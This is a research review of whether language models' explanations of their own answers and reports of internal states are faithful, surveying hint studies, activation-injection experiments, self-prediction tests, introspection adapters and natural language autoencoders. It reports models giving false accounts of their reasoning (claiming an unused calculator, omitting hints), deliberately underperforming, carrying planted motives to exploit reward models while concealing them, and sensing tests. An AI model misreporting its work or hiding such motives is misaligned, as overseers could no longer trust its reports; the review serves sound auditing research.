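In a third example, the user asked for the same cosine without suggesting an answer. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the model seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning it made up an answer without regard for the truth. They cannot rule out some computation that their method missed, but the statement about the calculator is false either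 way.

The written steps for the square root were accurate as far as the graph shows, but in both cosine examples the model misstated where a value came from. In the example where it worked backwards, it also left out the hint, but its more serious error was to present 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

Barez and colleagues judge the reply about carrying the 1 more leniently. They call it "lossy, not false" because it omits the lookup features. That seems too generous if the reply is meant as a record of the model's steps. The reply also describes a carry, which nobody has found in that model.

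These traced examples show that false attribution happens, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and they call the setting somewhat artificial. Their method does not trace what causes a model to attend to one part of the text over another, so they could not explain why the model used the hint. The cosine examples do not quite fit the phrase "after the fact", since the model wrote its false working before the final answer.

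### Do the usual tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful, but they also argue that the standard tests cannot settle the question. Most of these tests involve changing the input, often by removing the words that an explanation cites, and checking whether the output changes. In their view, such tests depend on three assumptions that do not hold for language models.

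One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice, so one run proves little.

Another assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. But language models can change their answers because of a comma or a capital letter, so an edit may change the answer for reasons unrelated to what the new words mean.

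The tests also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. But a language model may rely on what it learned in training, and so may still call a review negative after someone deletes every word that expresses a feeling. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can count against an explanation that cited those words. However, it is weak evidence that the words played no part in the original answer, since another cause may have been enough to produce the same answer without them.

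Random variation and sensitivity to wording are poor explanations of the main results in two of the studies above. Rastogi used settings that made each model repeat its original choice exactly, and used the irrelevant sentence to measure how much any edit would disturb that choice. Hao and colleagues took 100 samples for each list. These objections are more damaging to a test that deletes a few words once and treats an unchanged answer as proof of confabulation.

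Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to treat self-explanations as arguments that people can assess. A doctor could check whether the symptoms a model cites support its diagnosis, however the model reached it. This is sensible advice about using explanations, but it doesn't settle whether they accurately describe how the model produced its answer.

### Explanations that help others predict

The main defence of self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model gives a patient's young age as the reason he probably does not have heart disease, an observer would expect a different answer for an older patient with the same symptoms.

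They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

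gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, equivalent to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Each of the 18 models' explanations improved accuracy on average.

About 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The principle therefore cannot fully explain its first choice, and GPT-5.2 did not mention sex in its explanation.

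The average result is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the processes they describe took place. A model might say of a sum, "I added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens." An observer could use that explanation to predict the model's answer to any sum it gets right, even if the model never carries anything, because different procedures can give the same answers.

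An explanation can also predict behaviour because both draw on the same common knowledge, as may have happened with the models that chose washing machines. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, observers almost perfectly predicted what would influence participants' ratings of intelligence, without access to the participants' minds.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help as much as a model's own. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but only slightly. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with another's. The advantage in the other families was between 1.7 and 3 percentage points.

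So an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, as the confabulation view would predict. The rest is a problem for the strongest version of that view, because this extra gain meets Nisbett and Wilson's own condition for self-awareness, that a report should be more accurate than an observer's. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the Gemma 3 models, which write none, also had an advantage.

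That advantage need not come from access to the process that produced a particular answer. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may instead have learned facts about themselves during training. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a golfer who says he is grouchy because he is always grouchy when he fails to break 100. He may know this about himself better than a stranger would, but he learned it by noticing a pattern over many rounds rather than by observing what caused his mood today.

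## Does the report draw on the process it describes?

Like the golfer, a language model may describe itself accurately by drawing on what it has learned about itself, other models or people in general. An accurate self-report is therefore weak evidence that the report draws on the process it describes. Because a model may use a hint without mentioning it, an omission is also weak evidence that the report does not.

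Researchers can test whether a report draws on the process it describes in two ways. They can change something inside the model and see whether the report changes, or compare the report with the guess of an observer who has no access to the model's internal states. They have applied these methods to very different kinds of reports, and success with one kind does not show that a model will succeed with another. For example, a model that can tell when someone has tampered with its activations may still be wrong about why it chose an answer.

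### Reports of injected concepts

Lindsey picked the injected capitals by hand, so he also ran a systematic test with 50 random words. For each word, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that stands for the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and ran the injection test with each pattern.

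Another Claude model graded the replies. To pass, a reply had to report an injected thought before naming it, identify the concept correctly and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20 per cent of the time when concepts were injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers, where injection worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Some failures suggest that a concept can affect a reply without the model recognising it. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

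For Lindsey, an introspective report must be accurate, grounded and produced by an internal route, and the model must also have represented the fact that it has the thought before reporting it. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model might begin with "I am thinking about", a normal way to answer, and then write "love" only because the stimulation had made that word likely. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, since making "love" more likely does not by itself lead the model to answer "yes". He accepts that this test gives only indirect evidence of the representation.

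Injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". Claude Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" any more often.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it said something. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's reply, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation but added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before that reply. This time, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's account of its intention must have depended on its earlier activations. Its claim that the word was intentional was therefore grounded, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word both times.

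*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) sums up two criticisms other researchers have made of how much these reports convey: that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it, and that intervening shifts their answers towards "yes". Neither fully explains Lindsey's result. His 20 per cent includes only trials in which the model named the right concept. He also found no shift towards "yes" when he asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions, though other models may well have that bias.

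*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a more basic objection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same occasions, so a correct "yes" could mean either. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but nobody directly alters its activations. A model that can recognise interventions should answer that nothing was injected. Four open models often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

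They conclude that the models detect that something is odd, but not that someone has intervened. They also doubt that accuracy alone could show that a model monitors itself. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might be right nearly every time, and its output would depend on the activations, but it would not represent them as the system's own state. Researchers would need to know how the model produces the report to tell such a rule from real self-monitoring.

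This objection weakens claims about self-monitoring more than claims about grounding. A smoke alarm that also goes off for steam still responds to smoke. Similarly, a report of something unusual may depend on the model's internal state in both conditions, because the misleading prompt changes that state too. But the listener can no longer infer from a "yes" that someone tampered with the model.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. They gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to answer with the affected word's label or "none". The researchers looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model could not rely on text it had already written in its reply.

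Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, whereas guessing one of the ten positions would be right in 10 per cent. These scores are probably higher than they would be for ordinary concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also gave many false alarms, correctly answering "none" in only 63 per cent of trials without an injection.

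Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from different positions in the text. Zou and colleagues found 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, that affect whether the model reports a change at all. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with values from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. The opposite replacement led it to report injections that had not happened. In a later layer, one or two "router" heads help determine which position the model names. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different word, the models most often named that word instead, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

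This is strong evidence of grounding, because it shows part of the route from the altered state to the report. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the detected change through an internal route and does not just translate it directly into an answer. Singh and colleagues would require more, but much of this disagreement is about what to call "introspection". The reports describe a disturbance that a researcher planted, and do not give the model's reasons for anything it does.

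### What an outsider could have said

Another way to test self-knowledge is to look for privileged access. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first. If a model learns about itself only from such examples, the other model should predict it just as well.

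Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. On tasks that neither had seen in training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. More examples did not eliminate Llama's advantage in predicting itself, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

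After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by training the model on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new facts about its own behaviour. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a description of itself.

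They suggest that the model simulates its own answer. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also limit what the result shows, because a model could work out that it would say "Fuji" without knowing anything about why it would say that rather than "Everest".

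The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on the task most relevant to explanations. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate about its own answers, well above the 50 per cent baseline, but GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate about Llama's. Llama had learned something true about how it responds to pressure, but another model could learn it equally well.

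*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for training on how a model's behaviour changes with the prompt. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about themselves and data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. However, the paper also cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that did find privileged access, so the evidence on hints is not all negative.

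A model can predict its own behaviour better than another model does without introspecting. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that two models may behave differently. Llama's answers to questions about itself might match its behaviour best because the same training produced both, not because Llama introspected. A fairer test would compare Llama's predictions with those of an almost identical model.

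They tested 21 open models without any special training. In one experiment, they measured which of two sentences a model considers more grammatical in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The other measure, which they call "meta", uses the model's answer when someone asks which sentence is better. If model A has privileged access, then

correlation(Meta of A, Direct of A) > correlation(Meta of A, Direct of B)

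should hold even when B is nearly the same as A. For example, B might be a copy that went through the same training from a different random starting point.

A model's answers about sentences matched a close relative's probabilities about as well as its own, and the match was worse only for clearly unrelated models. The models usually favoured the grammatical sentence in both their answers and their probabilities, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. But the two measures agreed only weakly, so the knowledge a model uses to talk about grammar may differ from the knowledge it uses to write.

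A simpler case is a model's report of its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Comșa and Shanahan accepted one such report as minimal introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare it to the report of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them while they slept, and correctly says they have a fever. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

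Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They then showed the sentences to other models and asked them to judge the temperature. The models that had written the sentences did no better than these observers, and neither group did better than chance.

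The result undermines the claim that models can reliably report their temperature. It is weaker evidence about introspection in general because, as Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge, the model has no access to the temperature setting. A model may fail to report something it cannot access and still be able to report a state that its own layers computed.

Researchers have also tried asking models about states that do exist inside them. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could match the models' performance using only the input words, before any layer had processed them. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

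Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations in response to such labels. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, made this test stricter by having the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, so it could not succeed by writing a more cheerful or more moral sentence. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations, without learning how the researchers had calculated it. Four open models showed only small and inconsistent effects. In the plotted example, the activations became more positive over time even when the scores were random.

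For reports about general behaviour, the most sceptical result comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). In nine evaluations, models predicted how often they would do things like give in when a user pushes back, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, in different conditions. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, and asking about the model itself mainly made the predictions more flattering.

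This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations help observers more than another model's do. But they tested a model's explanations of specific answers, while *Strangers to Themselves* tested forecasts of how often a model would behave in a certain way. A specific explanation might carry a little information about the model that a general forecast lacks. Neither experiment checked whether a report drew on the process it described.

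### Reports of learned preferences

Predicting an output is different from knowing what produced it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models can report how much weight they give to different factors in a decision. *Self-Interpretability* used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 100 characters, including Macbeth shopping for a flat. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same design for their example of Gregor Samsa and washing machines.

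For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as floor area and ceiling height. The character always prefers the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Common sense could not help them much, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and they could not reread their choices while reporting.

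The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights their choices revealed was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the same questions gave correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models could describe something they had learned, although nobody had taught them to describe it.

That does not show where the reports came from. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected. Training on the choices might, as a side effect, have created a separate disposition to state the right weights. A model would then hold the same information twice, once for choosing and once for reporting. Its reports would be accurate but not grounded, because changing the information it uses for choosing would not change its reports.

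Atkinson and colleagues investigated this possibility by comparing two versions of Qwen3-32B saved at different points in its training on such choices.

| Correlation | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights revealed by choices and the character's true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights reported and weights revealed by choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model already chose well at the earlier point but could not yet describe how. Its reports then became much more accurate while its choices improved only modestly, again without any training on reports.

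The training left the model's original weights unchanged and stored what the model learned in a small set of added weights, called an adapter. To locate the preferences, the researchers removed the adapter from one layer after another. In the later version, the removals took effect five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues think the preferences may have moved early enough that the model's existing means of putting things into words could use them.

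They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B. When they trained all 40 of its layers, the model chose well but reported badly. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but not when they trained only later layers. So where a model stores a preference seems to affect whether it can report that preference.

They then looked for a sign that the model uses the same parts to decide and to report. They made 32 pairs of models by adding a second, smaller adapter to each version of Qwen3-32B. Both models in a pair learned one new character from the same data and chose well, but only the models built on the later version reported their preferences faithfully.

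For each model, the researchers turned the small adapter up gradually from off to fully on. As they did so, they estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once while the model chose between two options and once while it stated the weights. This gave them two long lists of scores, a for deciding and b for reporting, and they compared the lists using

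attribution similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The measure multiplies each score in one list by the matching score in the other, adds up the results, and divides by the overall magnitudes of both lists. It is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and close to 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

The measure averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the unfaithful models, the parts that mattered most for deciding were 11 layers later than those for reporting, while in the faithful models they were at the same layer. Nobody has to understand a report to calculate the measure, so in principle it would work even if the model reported its preferences in code.

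Since the scores only approximate causal effects, Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This makes it much less plausible that the faithful models stored two separate copies of each preference.

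The measure cannot yet reliably tell whether an individual model's reports are faithful, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose accurate reports do not draw on whatever guides its choices. All the faithful models were also built on one version of Qwen3-32B and all the unfaithful ones on another, so some other difference between the versions may contribute to the gap in scores. Within the earlier version alone, which reported some characters' preferences better than others, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.2.

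These are reports of dispositions, and a model can report a disposition accurately while giving a false account of a single decision. Suppose a model correctly reports that quietness matters most to Gregor Samsa, but then chooses a quiet washing machine only because a hint in the prompt recommended it. If the model said it chose that machine because the machine is quiet, its explanation would be false. To test such an explanation, researchers have to find out what the explanation depends on.

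### The reason for a single answer

Arshia Eftekharizadeh ran such a test in *What Would Falsify It?*, using an influence whose effect was already known. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying an expert had concluded that a certain option was right. The expert's option was always wrong. Eftekharizadeh measured how much more often models chose that option with the sentence than without it, then asked them to complete an explanation beginning "Because".

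| Model | Rise in the expert's wrong answer | Explanations that cited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | at most 1.8% |

Judging only by their text, the explanations almost always left out a major cause, like those in the earlier studies of hints. But the expert's sentence might still have affected how the models wrote their explanations. Even if a model had cited the expert, that alone would not show self-knowledge. The sentence is still in the prompt when the model explains itself, so the model could cite it as easily as any other reader could.

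Eftekharizadeh therefore asked whether the computation behind the explanation depends on which option the expert named. The study kept the answer in the text fixed, so any intervention could affect only the explanation. It examines several kinds of evidence that researchers often treat as proof of this dependence, and pairs each with a control.

Copying activations is one of them. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the computation that produced the answer into the computation that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's predictions for how the explanation would begin. However, activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by almost the same amount, 0.189 compared with 0.194. The shift therefore came from inserting activations from another computation, regardless of what the expert had said.

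The main test looks for a direction in the activations that represents the expert's choice. Information about that choice was easy to find, since a simple model of the activations accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation between runs with different recommendations. But information can be present in a model without affecting what it writes. Eftekharizadeh therefore removed the direction and checked whether the explanation changed. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the edit is

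h(new) = h − (h · v) v

which takes away whatever part of h lies along v and leaves the rest. A second version of the edit replaces that part with the value it would have had if the expert had named another option. In both cases, Eftekharizadeh measured how far the model's predictions for the first word of the explanation moved, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the expert's choice in the prompt.

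Any edit to a model's activations may disturb what it writes next, so the result needs a comparison. A simple comparison is to remove a typical random direction. A stricter one is to scramble the labels that record which option the expert named, use the same method on the same activations to find a new direction, and remove that. The new direction should carry no information about the expert's choice, so if removing it has a similar effect, the original result was probably a by-product of the method.

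This happened in Llama-3.2-3B, where removing the real direction had the largest effect in the study, though it was only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. The effect clearly exceeded that of a random direction, and many researchers would have stopped at that comparison. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. A rule fixed in advance required this share to be clearly less than half, so the result did not pass.

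The two Qwen models also failed. In Qwen3-1.7B, the edits had no measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, the replacement edit had about 0.01 per cent of the natural effect, and it also failed the scrambled-label test.

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later under the same rules, passed when the edit replaced the direction but not when it removed it. Eftekharizadeh reports two other possible reasons for the pass. First, the replacement edits were about three times as large for the real direction as for the scrambled one, and about twelve times as large as for the random one, so the larger effect may be due to the size of the edit. Second, changing the expert's choice also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion, so the explanation might depend on that agreement and not on which option the expert named.

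Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access is "not established", which leaves open that the models have it. The edits changed one direction at one position in the text, so they would have missed information that the models store in a more complicated form or spread over several positions. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read, but the models may use that information at a different layer when they explain the answer. And because the answer in the text was always the expert's, the models sometimes had to explain an answer they had not given. Failing to find a link makes it less likely that the explanations are grounded, but how much less depends on how likely the search was to find a link if there was one.

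Nobody has yet run a test like this on the reply about carrying the 1. Researchers could leave the answer 95 in the text, alter the activations from the last-digit and rough-size paths that the model used to compute it, and then ask the model how it got 95. For comparison, they would ask the same question after an equally large edit unrelated to the sum. If the model still described the school method whichever path they altered, that would support Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that it learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. If its description changed with the path, the reply would be at least partly grounded, even if the carry it described never happened.

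## Training models to put their internal states into words

When a model's reports about itself are unreliable, researchers can try to train it to give better ones. This requires correct answers to train on, which often come from interpretability tools when the questions are about the model's internals. The resulting explanations look like self-reports because a model writes them, but researchers have trained it to make them match measurements of the network.

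### Training on the results of experiments

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer several kinds of question about a network. One is what a feature responds to. The researchers insert the feature into the model in place of a word, and the model should reply with a description such as "city names". The correct answers come from an automated procedure that describes each feature by examining the texts in which it is active.

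Other questions are about the outcome of an experiment. If activations from "Rome is the capital of" replaced some of those in "Paris is the capital of", would the model still output "France", and if not, what would it output? If someone removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, would the model's answer change, and to what? The researchers ran these experiments to get the correct answers.

They trained a copy of the model under study and, for comparison, a different model. For the feature descriptions, they studied Llama-3.1-8B and used Qwen3-8B as the comparison. For the experiments, they swapped the two.

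| Question | Trained copy of the same model | Trained different model | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of swapping activations (exactly right) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint (exactly right) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. But a closely related model can do just as well. Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, with a score of 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues suggest that a model explains another well when their activations are similar. If so, a model's close relatives share whatever privileged access it has to itself,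 much as Song and colleagues found for judgements of grammar.

The result for hints seems to conflict with earlier experiments, in which models predicted a hint's effect on their own answers no better than other models did. One possible reason is that a model can simulate the answer it would give without the hint, which would not require information about how the hint affected its original answer.

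Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. They train a copy of the model to describe the original, which stays fixed, so the trained copy is no longer exactly the same as the model it describes.

### Adapters that describe a model's habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred versions of Llama-3.3-70B and gave each one a habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. Because they had planted the habits, they knew what each version should report. They then trained a single adapter to make any version it was attached to describe its own habit. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

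The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden habits that researchers have trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its habit. At least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool. The team also tested nine models that complied with harmful requests written in cipher. The adapter revealed this compliance at least once for seven of the nine models, but it never mentioned the cipher.

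A harder case was a model whose developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, a program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. This hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits. Over 100 questions, the model admitted 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the motive.

The main weakness is false alarms: the adapter tends to make a model report some of the habits used in training even when it has none of them. In one test, 33 per cent of replies from two models that deliberately underperformed described such behaviour, but so did about 16 per cent of replies from models that did not deliberately underperform.

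Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. In a smaller model, adding a single fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and a vector that small can hardly contain descriptions of many different habits. They do not claim that the reports pass the test of privileged access that Binder and colleagues proposed.

### From activation to text and back

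In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a way to train a model to describe activations without correct descriptions to learn from. A natural language autoencoder uses three copies of a model.

The first copy stays fixed. While it reads a text, the researchers record its activations at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. These activations form a list of numbers, h.

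The second copy, the verbaliser, receives a standard prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of one word. It is not given the text that produced h. It writes four or five short passages.

The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to recover h from them. The error is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

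where V(h) is the verbaliser's description and R(V(h)) is the list of numbers that the reconstructor produces from it. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small one. The researchers report success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

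This objective does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They train the verbaliser to imitate these summaries, and later use a penalty to keep its writing close to that style. They admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

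The descriptions can still pick out states that affect behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

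### Unspoken suspicions and a planted motive

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic looked for signs of unstated awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of at least one token showed it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations from users who agreed to share their data for training.

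These figures are useful for comparing settings, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that they are not estimates of how strongly the model believes it is in a test. Each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged, so if positive descriptions occurred at random, a rate of about one in 170 would be enough to flag 26 per cent of transcripts.

The measure responded to experiments as expected. It rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with testing and fell when they pushed the other way. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But they argue that it could represent the artificial style of a prompt or the format of a benchmark rather than a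 belief about being tested. For example, one description that counted as a sign of awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise a familiar kind of problem without suspecting that it is being tested.

Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same planted motive of exploiting reward models. An AI auditor had to discover the motive without access to the training data that created it. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In successful attempts, it typically got the model to show an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and found descriptions that linked the habit to known flaws in reward models.

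The autoencoder helped the auditor find the motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. The introspection adapter revealed habits but no motive. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the two kinds of training reveal different information.

### What a good reconstruction proves

The descriptions often contain invented details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not include it. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the text, but they have no equally simple check on a claim about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and try to confirm them by other methods.

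Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction cannot establish the claims that matter most, which are about what a state does. They imagine a description with two parts. One part lists words that activate the state, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", while the other claims that the state is a decision by the model to break bad news gently. A reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the list of words alone, so the claim about a decision could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

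Šekrst and Geld accept that the rabbit experiment shows changing a description can matter, but they point out that the evidence came from altering the model and watching what it wrote. The reconstruction score alone would not have shown that the state was a plan for a rhyme.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much individual claims contribute to the reconstruction score. Dingeto took descriptions from a publicly available autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. Only about 2 per cent of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. That figure is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28 per cent of the time. Still, the reconstructions were good overall, so they seem to depend mainly on the gist of the descriptions.

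Dingeto also found a more worrying failure in small artificial models, where he knew what each activation contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor recover the activation. When he substituted a separately trained reconstructor, most of the coded wording stopped helping, while true claims still helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction.

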